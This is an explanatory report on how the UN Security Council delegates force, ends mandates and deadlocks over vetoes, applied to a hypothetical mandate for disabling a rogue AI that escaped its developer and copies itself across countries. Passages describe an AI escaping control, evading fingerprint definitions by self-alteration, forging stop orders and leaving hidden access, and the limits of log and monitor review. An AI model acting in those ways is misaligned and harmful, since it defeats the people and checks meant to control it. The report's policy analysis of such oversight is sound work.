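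The company heads who spoke to the Council in September all asked for better reporting. Xinhua reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a way to notify governments of incidents that affect global security, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for companies to share full records of what their agents did. These proposals would help most if companies had to report early warnings as well as disasters that had already happened. OpenAI had its first warning in May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but kept it inside one team.

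Large-scale monitoring would also produce many false alarms. If a system caught 99 percent of dangerous training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones, and one run in 10,000 were dangerous, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. A second, equally accurate check on the flagged runs would cut this to about one false alarm for every real one, but only if the two checks made their mistakes independently. Two checks that relied on the same AI model might easily be wrong about the same runs.

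Governments would also have to trust the monitor. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with American models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work, so it turned to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A private company can make that choice easily. An American official would be much less willing to accept a Chinese model's analysis as evidence against an American developer, and a Chinese official would be just as reluctant to accept an American model's analysis as evidence against a Chinese developer. One solution is to share the raw data and let each government analyze it. The international network that detects nuclear tests works this way, and all its member states receive the readings. But an explosion shakes the ground in many countries at once, whereas most of the evidence about an AI system is on its developer's servers.

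The UN already has a body that could help governments interpret such evidence. According to *AI explained*, from the UN's information service for Western Europe (UNRIC), the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. The panel has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel describes its job as recording where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. The panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident as the Assembly opened in September, in time for the Council's meeting.

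The panel could give the Council's members a common account of what a type of AI system can do and how likely it is to escape control. They would then at least start from the same technical facts, which they did not have over Iraq until Blix and ElBaradei reported. But the panel took about two months to produce its brief, and by then OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had all published their own accounts. The panel also has no inspectors and no right to enter a laboratory, so its experts would know little more than anyone else if a developer refused to cooperate.

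### Why shared facts may not be enough

In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a team, drawn from the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team concluded that Syria's government had released the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun, where dozens of people died. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the team's methods and vetoed the renewal of its mandate. Russia had voted for the investigation in 2015, when it could not be certain whom the investigators would blame. Governments that want an impartial body to judge AI incidents should therefore create it before they know whose system will be suspected first, and should not let one member close it down afterward.

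Governments can also disagree in good faith. Two of them might accept the panel's estimate that a system has a 10 percent chance of escaping and causing great harm, and agree that destroying it would remove the danger. By the earlier formula for expected loss, destroying it is worth doing only if a missed threat would be more than nine times as bad as a mistaken strike. A government that thinks a missed threat would be twenty times as bad will vote to act. The government that hosts the system, which would lose an expensive data center and perhaps its lead in AI, may put the figure at five and vote against. More research could improve the 10 percent estimate, but it would not settle how to weigh one country's loss against the risk to everyone else.

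## From a resolution to action: how the Council delegates force

The Council commands no soldiers, aircraft or cyber units, so even when its members agree on what a threat justifies, it can only permit governments that have such forces to act. Much of its influence over what happens next depends on how it words that permission.

### Why the Council has no forces

The Charter's drafters planned for the Council to have forces on call, which members would supply through agreements under Article 43. Article 45 required members to keep air force units ready for urgent operations. Under Article 47, a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, would direct any forces the Council received.

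Chesterman describes a movement in the 1930s and 1940s to put air power under international control. The Soviet delegation took up the idea in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, where the great powers outlined the Charter, but the delegates settled for national units that the Council could call on. Many earlier plans for a world force had really meant one country's armed services, usually the planner's own, operating under an international flag.

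The Military Staff Committee began work in 1946 and reported in 1947 that its members agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles. The Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to contribute forces of the same size and kind. The others wanted contributions that were comparable overall, which would have let the United States supply most of the ships and planes. They also disagreed about where to station the forces and how soon to withdraw them after an operation. Each great power would have helped build an army that its rivals might direct or station near its borders. In 1948 the committee told the Council that it could not finish its work. Chesterman notes that the committee still meets but has had no formal agenda since that report. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

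UN peacekeepers do not give the Council an army of its own. Governments lend these soldiers to the UN, which usually deploys them with the host country's consent, and few missions could defeat an army.

### Permission, volunteers and reports

In place of Article 43, the Council adopts a resolution that permits states to use "all necessary means", diplomatic language for force, to achieve a stated purpose. Governments that volunteer choose a commander among themselves, pay their own costs and report to the Council while they act. The Charter does not describe this procedure, but lawyers usually justify it by combining Article 42 with Article 48, which allows the Council to have only some members carry out its decisions.

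No government has to volunteer. The ones that volunteer keep control of their forces and know far more about the operation than the other Council members. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that is better informed and may have different aims. An employer with this problem can choose among candidates, watch the work and dismiss someone who does it badly. The Council, however, often has only one candidate capable of leading a large operation, and that candidate may be a permanent member that helped write its own instructions.

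### Four mandates

The Council has worded its mandates in very different ways.

| | Korea, 1950 | Kuwait, 1990 | Libya, 2011 | Gaza, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 83 and 84 | 678 | 1973 | 2803 |
| Purpose | Repel the attack and restore peace in the area | Carry out the resolutions on Kuwait and restore peace in the area | Protect civilians under threat of attack and enforce a no-fly zone | Demilitarize Gaza, protect civilians, help secure borders, train police and do "additional tasks" |
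| Votes for, against and abstaining | 7, 1, 0 (resolution 83); 7, 0, 3 (resolution 84) | 12, 2, 1 | 10, 0, 5 | 13, 0, 2 |
| Command | The United States | Left to the volunteers | Left to the volunteers or regional organizations | A unified command acceptable to the Board of Peace |
| End date | None | None | None | 31 December 2027 |
| Reports | "As appropriate" | Regularly | Immediately, plus monthly reports from the Secretary-General | In writing every six months |

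The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in June 1950 because the government in Taipei still held China's seat, so it was absent when the Council recommended in resolution 83 that states help South Korea. Yugoslavia voted against the resolution, and Egypt and India did not vote. Ten days later, in *Resolution 84 (1950)*, the Council recommended that states put their troops under an American commander and authorized him to use the UN flag. President Harry Truman chose General Douglas MacArthur the next day (Truman Library, 1950).

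MacArthur took his orders from Washington. The Soviet delegate returned in August and could then veto any attempt to change the mandate. In October, American troops crossed into North Korea with the approval of the General Assembly, where no veto applies, and China soon entered the war. Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 for publicly challenging his policy. The Council had no part in the decision, although MacArthur commanded under its resolution.

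*Resolution 678 (1990)* gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, after which states could use force, with no end date. Cuba and Yemen voted against it, and China abstained. The Council named no commander, and the United States led the coalition. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, then Secretary-General, said during the war that the Council mostly learned about operations afterward, from the members carrying them out.

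The coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait, even though its mandate to "restore international peace and security in the area" could have covered much more. President George H. W. Bush and his adviser Brent Scowcroft later wrote that going on to Baghdad would have exceeded the UN mandate and broken up the coalition. Military action under a loosely worded mandate can therefore stay limited if the leading state needs partners who want limits. But the loose wording remained in force, and the American and British governments relied on it to justify invading Iraq twelve years later.

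In February 2011, Muammar Qaddafi's government in Libya began to put down an uprising by force. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone on 12 March, as Qaddafi's troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. Five days later the Council authorized member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. States that volunteered had to notify the Secretary-General before they acted, and NATO had taken command of the operation by the end of the month.

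*Resolution 2803 (2025)*, on Gaza, has an extra layer of delegation. The Council welcomed the Board of Peace, a new organization that President Donald Trump chairs, as the territory's temporary administration. It authorized the Board and states working with it to set up an International Stabilization Force, and left strategic guidance of the force to the Board. The Council found that the situation threatened "regional peace" but did not mention Chapter VII. China and Russia abstained (United Nations, 2025).

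The Board's first report to the Council, *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2026), lists 28 member states, of which only the United States is a permanent member of the Council. Israel also belongs to the Board. An American general, Jasper Jeffers, commands the force, and five countries signed a declaration in February that they intended to send troops. The Board's remit may extend beyond Gaza, because its charter does not confine it to the territory, according to AFP's *Gaza peace board eyes next steps after Israel OKs pilot force* (2026).

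More than a year after the resolution, the force has still not deployed. The armed group Hamas accepted a plan in July 2026 to give up its weapons and hand over the government of Gaza, but neither side has carried out its commitments. Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026) reports that on 29 November Israel's government approved what it called an initial pilot, under a narrower mandate than the Council's. Global Issues quotes Israel's foreign ministry as giving the force "one mission: disarming Hamas". The Council had also told the force to protect civilians. Local health authorities count 1,679 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire began in October 2025.

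The first troops will probably come from Morocco and Uganda. Jeffers told reporters on 3 December that they would start in Rafah, in southern Gaza, and that he could take in up to 500 soldiers within sixty days, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). Indonesia, one of the five countries that signed in February, is readying troops but waiting to learn what Israel has agreed to, as The Jerusalem Post's *Indonesia awaits clarity on Israel deal for Gaza multinational force* reports. The Council authorized a broad mission, but Israel controls access to Gaza and each contributing country decides whether to send troops, so in practice the force can do only what they all accept.

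The Board also reports on its own work. In May it called Hamas's refusal to disarm the main obstacle and described large improvements in aid. The leaders of three major humanitarian organizations told journalists after the Council's meeting that this did not fully reflect the hardships in Gaza (The National, 2026). *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas* (Cornwell, 2026) describes a more critical twelve-page report in November, which accused both sides of breaking their commitments. *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (Lee and Amiri, 2026) adds that the report attributed the delay in sending the force to missing Israeli approvals. An agent's reports can therefore be frank about other people's failures but are less reliable about its own. The Council learned of the aid organizations' objections only because those organizations were also working in Gaza.

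### How the Libya mandate stretched

Air strikes led by Britain, France and the United States stopped Qaddafi's advance on Benghazi within days, before NATO took command, but the campaign lasted seven months. In April 2011 Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint newspaper article that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue while he was in power to keep civilians protected. France dropped weapons to rebels, and several governments sent them military advisers. The rebels captured and killed Qaddafi in October, after NATO aircraft struck his convoy.

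Governments that had let the resolution pass felt deceived. South Africa, which had voted for it, complained that NATO had gone beyond protecting civilians to pursue regime change. In 2016 the foreign affairs committee of Britain's House of Commons reached much the same conclusion and found that British ministers had not verified the threat to Benghazi's civilians. China and Russia cited Libya when they vetoed later resolutions on Syria.

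Defenders of the operation reply that no one could protect Libyan civilians while leaving intact the army that was attacking them. Qaddafi's forces shelled the city of Misrata for weeks after the Council had demanded a ceasefire. The Council's members could have limited the operation to Benghazi or to air patrols, but they authorized "all necessary measures" and excluded only an occupation. Ivo Daalder, the American ambassador to NATO, and James Stavridis, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, argued in 2012 that the alliance had saved tens of thousands of lives and called the operation a model intervention.

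This is fairly convincing for the spring of 2011, when government troops were besieging cities, but much weaker for the autumn, when the rebels were besieging Qaddafi's hometown of Sirte and NATO was bombing its defenders. The civilians in danger in Sirte were mostly on the government's side. The intervening governments had also shown little interest in an African Union ceasefire plan that Qaddafi accepted in April and the rebels rejected because it left him in office.

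Brazil, which had abstained on the Libya resolution, proposed a remedy in November 2011 called "responsibility while protecting". Governments would try peaceful means first and weigh the likely consequences before using force. The Council would limit each mandate's legal scope, operations and duration. Those who used force would have to keep to the letter and spirit of the mandate and avoid doing more harm than they prevented. Brazil also wanted the Council to monitor how states interpreted its resolutions and to hold those states accountable.

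Western governments worried that these conditions would delay or prevent action in an emergency, and Brazil stopped promoting the idea within about two years. The Gaza resolution sets an end date and requires regular written reports, both in the spirit of the proposal. But it also allows undefined "additional tasks" and creates no independent monitor of the force.

### Why mandates are hard to end

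The Council could hardly have ordered NATO to stop its 2011 campaign in Libya, because Britain, France and the United States were all taking part and any of them could have vetoed the order. Some defenders of the campaign still point out that the Council met repeatedly that year and never told NATO to stop. The Council ended the authorization only in late October, after Qaddafi was dead, when all its members agreed.

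David Caron, an American professor of international law, described in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy how a single permanent member can keep a measure in force even after the majority that created it has disappeared. Ending the measure takes a new decision, which that member can veto.

Caron was thinking partly of the sanctions the Council had imposed in August 1990 to constrain Iraq's government. By the late 1990s, China, France and Russia wanted to relax them. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Most of the sanctions lasted until May 2003, after American and British troops had removed the government.

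The command that the United States set up in Korea in 1950, on the Council's recommendation, was still operating more than seventy years later. In 1975 the General Assembly passed two contradictory resolutions on dissolving it. In 1999 the Council authorized international forces and a civil administration in Kosovo for an initial year, to continue after that unless it decided otherwise. The administration was still there a quarter of a century later, although about half of the world's governments had by then recognized Kosovo as independent. Russia opposes closing the administration.

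An end date solves this problem but allows any permanent member to veto a renewal. In February 1999, China vetoed the renewal of a UN force that was helping to keep war out of Macedonia, a few weeks after Macedonia had recognized Taiwan. Caron preferred that the Council include a different voting rule for termination in the original resolution.

| Rule in the original resolution | What it takes to continue | What it takes to stop | Who can decide alone |
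|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | Nothing | Nine votes and no veto | A permanent member that wants to continue |
| Fixed end date | Nine votes and no veto | Nothing | A permanent member that wants to stop |
| Permission lapses when nine members object | Nothing, unless nine object | Nine objections | Nobody |

The arrangement in the bottom row would not require an amendment to the Charter. If the members agreed at the start that the permission would lapse once nine of them objected, the lapse would be a condition of the original decision, not a new decision. The permanent members would still have to vote for this arrangement or at least abstain, and the state about to send its army has little reason to accept it.

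### Who could carry out an AI mandate

A body that authorized AI-based defensive action would depend on even fewer agents. Any competent air force could have helped to patrol Libya's skies, but perhaps only a handful of developers could build an AI service able to hunt down a highly capable system that resisted. Companies hold nearly all of that ability. Chesterman notes that by 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked, while international organizations like the UN often oppose the direct participation of companies.

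These agents could bargain hard. A developer might refuse to show the Council its code, insist on using its own staff, or ask for immunity from lawsuits. The Gaza resolution is a precedent for immunity, since it allows the Board and its members to arrange immunities for the force's personnel. Immunity for the company would make it harder to compensate people for a mistaken shutdown, unless a government agreed to pay instead.

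States could try to revive Article 43 by promising AI services, computing power and engineers in advance. They would probably repeat the arguments of 1947. The United States could contribute far more than France or Russia, and rivals would worry about how much influence this gave it. The American and Chinese governments would also be reluctant to show each other their best defensive tools. And a promised service would need constant updating, since it might fail against newer systems.

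A smaller commitment seems more realistic. States could name the teams they are prepared to send and let them rehearse together every year, without handing over any code. The authorizing body would then at least know, before an emergency, who could act and what they could do.

### A sample mandate for disabling a rogue AI

Suppose an AI system has escaped its developer's control in country A and is copying itself to rented machines in several other countries. Country A's government refuses to shut it down, and no state with a veto objects to an operation. The terms below are one way to avoid the weaknesses of the earlier mandates.

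| Term | Draft wording | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The system whose files match the digital fingerprints in the annex, and any altered copy that an expert panel adds | Yes for exact copies; altered ones take expert judgment |
| Permitted means | Cutting network links, canceling passwords, stopping the system and deleting its files; no physical damage and no tools that copy themselves | Only with access to the tools' code and the affected machines |
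| Territory | The named data center in A, and machines in states that consent in writing | Partly, through network records |
| Expiry | 72 hours after the first intrusion, when all access must end | The deadline, yes; hidden access, hardly |
| Logs | The agent sends a record of every command to three custodians in different countries as it happens | Later changes, yes; commands the agent left out, only by comparison with other records |
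| Stop authority | Any two of five named officers may halt the operation without giving reasons | Yes, in drills |
| Review | An independent panel publishes its findings within thirty days and hears claims for compensation | Yes |

A mandate could identify the rogue system it targets by a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who has both the file and the fingerprint can check that they match. But a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint, so a rogue system could escape the definition by altering itself slightly. The mandate therefore has to cover altered copies, and a state could stretch that provision to reach a competitor. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, so the acting state might claim that a rival's product was a version of the rogue system. Letting a panel decide what counts as an altered copy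 reduces this risk but takes time.

**Means and territory.** A's government could see much of what happened on machines in its own data center. Everyone else would have to choose between its account and the acting state's, and both would have reasons to mislead. Experts could examine the tools before the operation if the supplier allowed it, but they would also need to confirm that the agent used those same tools. Territory is harder to check than it was in Libya because a cloud company may move a customer's work between countries without telling anyone.

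**Expiry.** Three days is short by the Council's standards, but one system working at the pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would take about 10,000 actions in that time. Outsiders would know when the deadline passed, but they would find it very hard to prove that the agent had not left itself a hidden way back in. An army could not so easily leave troops behind in secret. The mandate could require the agent to hand over every password and access route it had used, so that A could disable them.

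If each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, changing an old entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. This protects what the agent recorded but doesn't show whether it recorded everything. To find missing commands, reviewers would have to compare the log with records from the affected machines. They would also have to read much of the log to find rare violations. If ten out of 10,000 entries exceeded the mandate, a reviewer who read 100 at random would have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one. A 90 percent chance would require reading roughly 2,000. A separate AI system could read every entry, but reviewers would then have to trust that system.

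**Stop authority.** This term directly addresses Caron's problem, since no single state could keep the operation going against the wishes of two officers. Drills would show whether the agent's systems stopped when told to. But stopping halfway might leave the rogue system damaged, alerted and still running. The rogue system might also try to forge the stop order, so the officers would need a secure way to prove their identity.

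**Review.** Everyone could see whether the panel had published on time, but the quality of its findings would depend on the evidence from the other terms. The panel should therefore be able to question the engineers and to say publicly when the agent had withheld information.

A mandate might also be too narrow to work. The rogue system could reach a new country an hour after the vote, or A's developer could restart it from a backup a day after the deadline. The acting state would then argue, as NATO's defenders did about Libya, that it could not remove the danger without dealing with those who kept causing it. The draft leaves out phrases such as "restore peace in the area" and "additional tasks", so going after the developer's other systems would take a new vote, which might fail. An authorizing body could reduce this problem by approving a few foreseeable extensions at the start, such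 as action against a copy in any country that asks for help.

### How AI changes control over the agent

Engineers could build into an AI service some limits that the Council can only ask an army to respect. They could restrict the service to a list of approved machines and give it passwords that expire after 72 hours. Before the Council voted, they could also run the service thousands of times against a copy of the target's network and show members what it did. Nobody could have rehearsed the Libya campaign this way. The service could also record everything it does, which soldiers do not do.

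These controls work only if the agent cannot remove them. An agent that runs the service could change the list of machines or keep the passwords valid for longer, unless someone outside held part of the keys. The service could, for example, be built to require codes from two countries before it enters a new network. The agent would have to agree to this even though it would slow the operation, and if it refused, there might be no other state able to carry out the operation.

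AI services would also add a link to the chain of delegation. The Council would instruct a government, the government would instruct a company, and the company would instruct a system that might misunderstand its task or ignore its limits. An operation to delete every copy of a rogue model could go badly wrong if the defending system looked for copies in places it wasn't allowed to search.

The biggest loss of control might come from needing fewer people. In 1990 the United States spent months moving several hundred thousand troops to the Gulf and needed bases in Saudi Arabia and money from its allies. Other governments could watch the preparations, and the coalition stopped at Kuwait partly because of its partners' wishes. A government with a capable AI service might need only one company and a few engineers, who could prepare in secret and finish before anyone objected. It would have no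 coalition to hold together, so the mandate and whoever held the other keys would have to provide the restraints that came from allies in 1991.

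## What happens when the Council is deadlocked

The Council must adopt a mandate before the mandate can restrain the state that carries it out. A decision body is deadlocked when it cannot decide because someone withholds consent that it needs. On the Council, this usually means that a permanent member has vetoed a proposal or is expected to. The government that wanted a mandate must then drop its plan or act without one.

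### The veto record

By the end of October 2026, the permanent members had cast 323 vetoes and blocked 267 draft resolutions and amendments. The UN's own list of vetoes, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, omits three amendments that Russia and the United States vetoed in 2023 and 2025. The figures below therefore rely mainly on two tables from SCProcedure, the companion website to a handbook on the Council's procedure: *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) and *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). The vetoes of September and October 2026 have been added.

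| Period | Proposals vetoed | Soviet Union or Russia | United States | United Kingdom | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1969 | 109 | 103 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1970–1989 | 84 | 11 | 67 | 27 | 14 | 2 |
| 1990–2010 | 24 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2011–October 2026 | 50 | 38 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 267 | 158 | 94 | 30 | 18 | 23 |

(Two of the 267 proposals failed in secret votes on choosing a Secretary-General, and the table doesn't assign those vetoes to anyone.)

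The early UN had a pro-Western majority, so the Soviet Union cast most of the vetoes. Fifty-one of its vetoes blocked applications for UN membership. Decolonization changed the majority, and the United States cast its first veto in 1970. Since then it has used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). France and Britain have not used the veto since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama. China has cast all of its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia.

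Recent vetoes have mostly been about a few wars. Of the 50 proposals vetoed since 2011, 18 were about Syria, 13 about Israel and the Palestinians, and 6 about Ukraine.

These totals are a rough guide to how often the Council fails. Several members can veto the same draft. France, Britain and the United States cast twelve vetoes in one day in April 1981 by rejecting four drafts on Namibia. Sponsors can also bring back a proposal they know will fail. The Soviet Union vetoed Italy's membership at least five times.

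A permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the proposal had enough votes to pass, as the UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015) explains. On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that eleven members supported. The Council then rejected a Russian draft, with three votes in favor, the United States against and eleven abstentions. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, points out that the United States did not need its veto, because the Russian draft was six votes short of passing. The Americans had proposed closing the UN's peacekeeping mission in April 2027, and the Russians had proposed keeping it for another year. Instead, its mandate ran out on 31 October.

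### The hidden veto

The threat of a veto can lead sponsors to weaken a draft or never put it to a vote. These hidden vetoes are the largest gap in the record because few leave a written trace. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan as places where such threats prevented meaningful action, and suggests that a research institute start documenting them. According to the United Nations, Myanmar's delegate told the General Assembly that "de facto vetoes" had paralyzed the Council on his country, where he said 8,000 people had died since the 2021 coup.

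A threatened veto can also change the content of a draft. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, Gulf states first proposed that the Council authorize "all necessary means" to keep ships moving through the Strait of Hormuz. According to *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026), they repeatedly weakened the text in the hope that China and Russia would abstain. These changes don't appear in the list of vetoes, which shows only the last version.

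In May, diplomats expected the same two members to veto a new American draft on the strait, L'Orient Today reported. *The Veto Initiative* (2024), an Assembly for Peace handbook entry updated on 30 August 2026, lists no veto of that draft, so the sponsors probably never asked for a vote.

### Where the Council still agrees

Most of what the Council puts to a vote passes.

| Year | Resolutions adopted | Proposals vetoed |
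|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 57 | 1 |
| 2022 | 54 | 4 |
| 2023 | 50 | 6 |
| 2024 | 46 | 7 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 |

The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) adds that only 61 percent of them were unanimous, compared with 84 percent between 2014 and 2023. Press statements, which need the agreement of all fifteen members, averaged 88 a year in the decade to 2022 but fell to 34 in 2025.

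The number of vetoes also fell in 2025, so vetoes cannot explain that year's drop in resolutions. Hidden vetoes may account for some of it, and a few missions have closed and no longer need resolutions to renew them.

The Council still works fairly well where no permanent member has much at stake. In 2025 it approved a larger force to fight gangs in Haiti, and its members agreed to support Syria's new government after years of vetoes over the old one. But the Council is nearly paralyzed when a permanent member is fighting a war or protecting a government that is. It would almost certainly be nearly paralyzed over a dangerous AI project in the United States or China too.

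### What the vetoes on Syria, Ukraine and Gaza changed

| | Syria, 2011–2023 | Ukraine, 2022–2025 | Gaza, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals vetoed | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| Vetoed by | Russia, ten times with China | Russia | The United States (seven), China and Russia (two) |
| What the sponsors wanted | Condemnation, sanctions, a criminal court referral, truces, chemical weapons investigations, aid crossings | Withdrawal of Russian troops, rejection of Russia's annexations, support for Ukraine's borders | Pauses in the fighting, a ceasefire, release of hostages, more aid |
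| Would the drafts have authorized force? | No | No | No |

None of these drafts would have sent anyone to stop the fighting. To judge what a veto caused, it helps to look for a similar measure that passed, or another reason governments might have held back.

Aid to Syria is the clearest case of vetoes directly reducing what the UN could do. In 2019 UN trucks could use four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. After China and Russia vetoed a renewal that December, the Council kept only two crossings, and after two more vetoes in July 2020 it kept one. In July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month extension for the last crossing, and the arrangement ended. Trucks returned that September with the Syrian government's permission, which it could withdraw.

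The effect of the eighteen vetoes on the course of the Syrian war is much harder to see. In August 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, Britain's parliament voted against military action and President Obama could not be sure of winning a vote in Congress. Domestic politics held both governments back more than the Council did. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 without Council authorization. In April 2018 it struck again with Britain and France, four days after Russia vetoed a new investigation of chemical attacks. Russia's own air campaign, which began in 2015 at the Syrian government's request, probably did more to prolong that government's rule than the vetoes did.

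On 25 February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that it withdraw, which eleven members had supported. The veto probably changed little on the battlefield. Three weeks later, Russia ignored an order from the International Court of Justice to suspend its operations. In February 2025, Russia vetoed two European amendments but let the Council adopt an American text calling for a swift end to the war, by ten votes to none with five abstentions (United Nations (2025)), and the fighting continued. Ukraine's supporters didn't need the Council's authorization to send weapons, because Article 51 lets states help a victim of attack.

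But Russia's veto ruled out worldwide sanctions, so no one proposed them in the Council, and China and India remained legally free to buy Russian oil. This hidden veto, which Russia never had to cast, may have mattered more than the recorded ones.

Gaza is the best comparison. The United States vetoed calls for a ceasefire in December 2023 and February 2024, then abstained in March 2024, when the Council demanded an immediate ceasefire for the month of Ramadan. The war continued through Ramadan and long afterward. In June 2025 all ten elected members sponsored a demand for a permanent ceasefire, and the United States cast the only vote against it, according to UN Geneva's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza* (2025). The United States, Qatar and Egypt mediated the ceasefires of January and October 2025.

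The United States might have had much more effect if it had voted in favor and threatened to stop supplying weapons to Israel, instead of abstaining. The veto was one result of American support for Israel, and removing the veto would not have ended that support.

In each of these wars, a failed vote left those already fighting free to continue. Outsiders who cared enough about the result sent weapons, aircraft or mediators without waiting for the Council. Where no outside government cares enough, as in Myanmar, deadlock can mean that outsiders do very little.

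### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo is the standard example of states using force without the Council's authorization because they expected a veto. It was a province of Serbia, within Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. In 1998 Serbian forces fought an Albanian guerrilla movement and drove an estimated 230,000 people from their homes. That September, the Council determined under Chapter VII that the situation threatened peace in the region, demanded a ceasefire, and said it would consider further measures if Yugoslavia did not comply. China abstained, and Russia voted in favor but made clear that it would not support force.

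NATO threatened air strikes in October, and Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to withdraw some troops and admit unarmed observers. The agreement broke down over the winter. In January 1999, observers found the bodies of about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak. At talks in France, the Albanian delegation accepted a plan for self-government under NATO protection, but Yugoslavia refused to let NATO troops in.

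NATO began bombing on 24 March. Its members had never asked the Council for authorization, because they were sure Russia would veto it and thought China might too.

Russia, joined by Belarus and India, which had no Council seats, drafted a resolution that called the bombing a flagrant violation of the Charter and demanded an immediate end to it. On 26 March, China, Namibia and Russia voted for it and the other twelve members voted against. Seven of the twelve (Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia) did not belong to NATO. The vote shows that the campaign had sympathy outside NATO. Some supporters of the war took it as a form of approval, but declining to condemn an attack does not authorize it. The draft could not have passed even with nine votes, because three of the countries doing the bombing had vetoes.

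NATO governments did not agree on a legal justification. The British government argued that states may use limited force to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Others pointed out that NATO was enforcing the Council's own demands, and Germany insisted that the case should not become a precedent. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, but the court found that it lacked jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the bombing was legal.

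The campaign lasted 78 days. Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians. During the campaign, Serbian forces expelled more than 800,000 Albanians from Kosovo and killed thousands, far more than before the bombing began. Milošević gave in at the start of June, and on 10 June the Council, with China again abstaining, authorized an international force and a UN administration for Kosovo. The Council thereby took responsibility for Kosovo after the war, though it did not retroactively approve the war itself.

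Sweden's prime minister set up an independent commission on Kosovo, chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham. In October 2000 the commission concluded that NATO's intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the war had freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. The commission also acknowledged that the bombing had failed to prevent the mass expulsions.

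The verdict depends heavily on trust in the governments that acted. If states may break the law when their cause is good enough, each will judge its own cause. When Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced the invasion of Ukraine in a 2022 speech, he mentioned the bombing of Belgrade without the Council's approval.

### The strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. The next day Israel attacked nuclear sites, missile bases, military commanders and scientists in Iran. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, including one deep under a mountain at Fordow. The fighting ended two days later. By official counts, more than a thousand people had died in Iran and about thirty in Israel.

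Neither Israel nor the United States had asked the Council to authorize its strikes on Iran. Israel argued that Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon and that the strikes were a response to an imminent threat to Israel's existence. The United States told the Council in a letter on 27 June that it had used force in collective self-defense with Israel, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Iran called the strikes aggression. Many international lawyers agreed that no Iranian nuclear attack had been imminent, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. China, Pakistan and Russia circulated a draft resolution calling for a ceasefire, but the Council never voted on it, so the United States did not have to use its veto.

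The two countries attacked Iran again in February 2026. Since the Council had not authorized the use of force, they could legally justify the attack only as self-defense. China's deputy ambassador later complained of two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). This war lasted much longer. UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran attacked commercial ships and that the Strait of Hormuz was still largely closed when the Council voted on the Gulf states' draft on 7 April.

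The final text encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts to protect shipping. It also demanded that Iran immediately stop attacking ships, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council vetoes resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Eleven members voted in favor, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and China and Russia vetoed it. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), it was doubtful that adopting such a weak text would have affected the war. The text still carried political weight because it had seemed to open a way to legitimize American military action, according to L'Orient Today.

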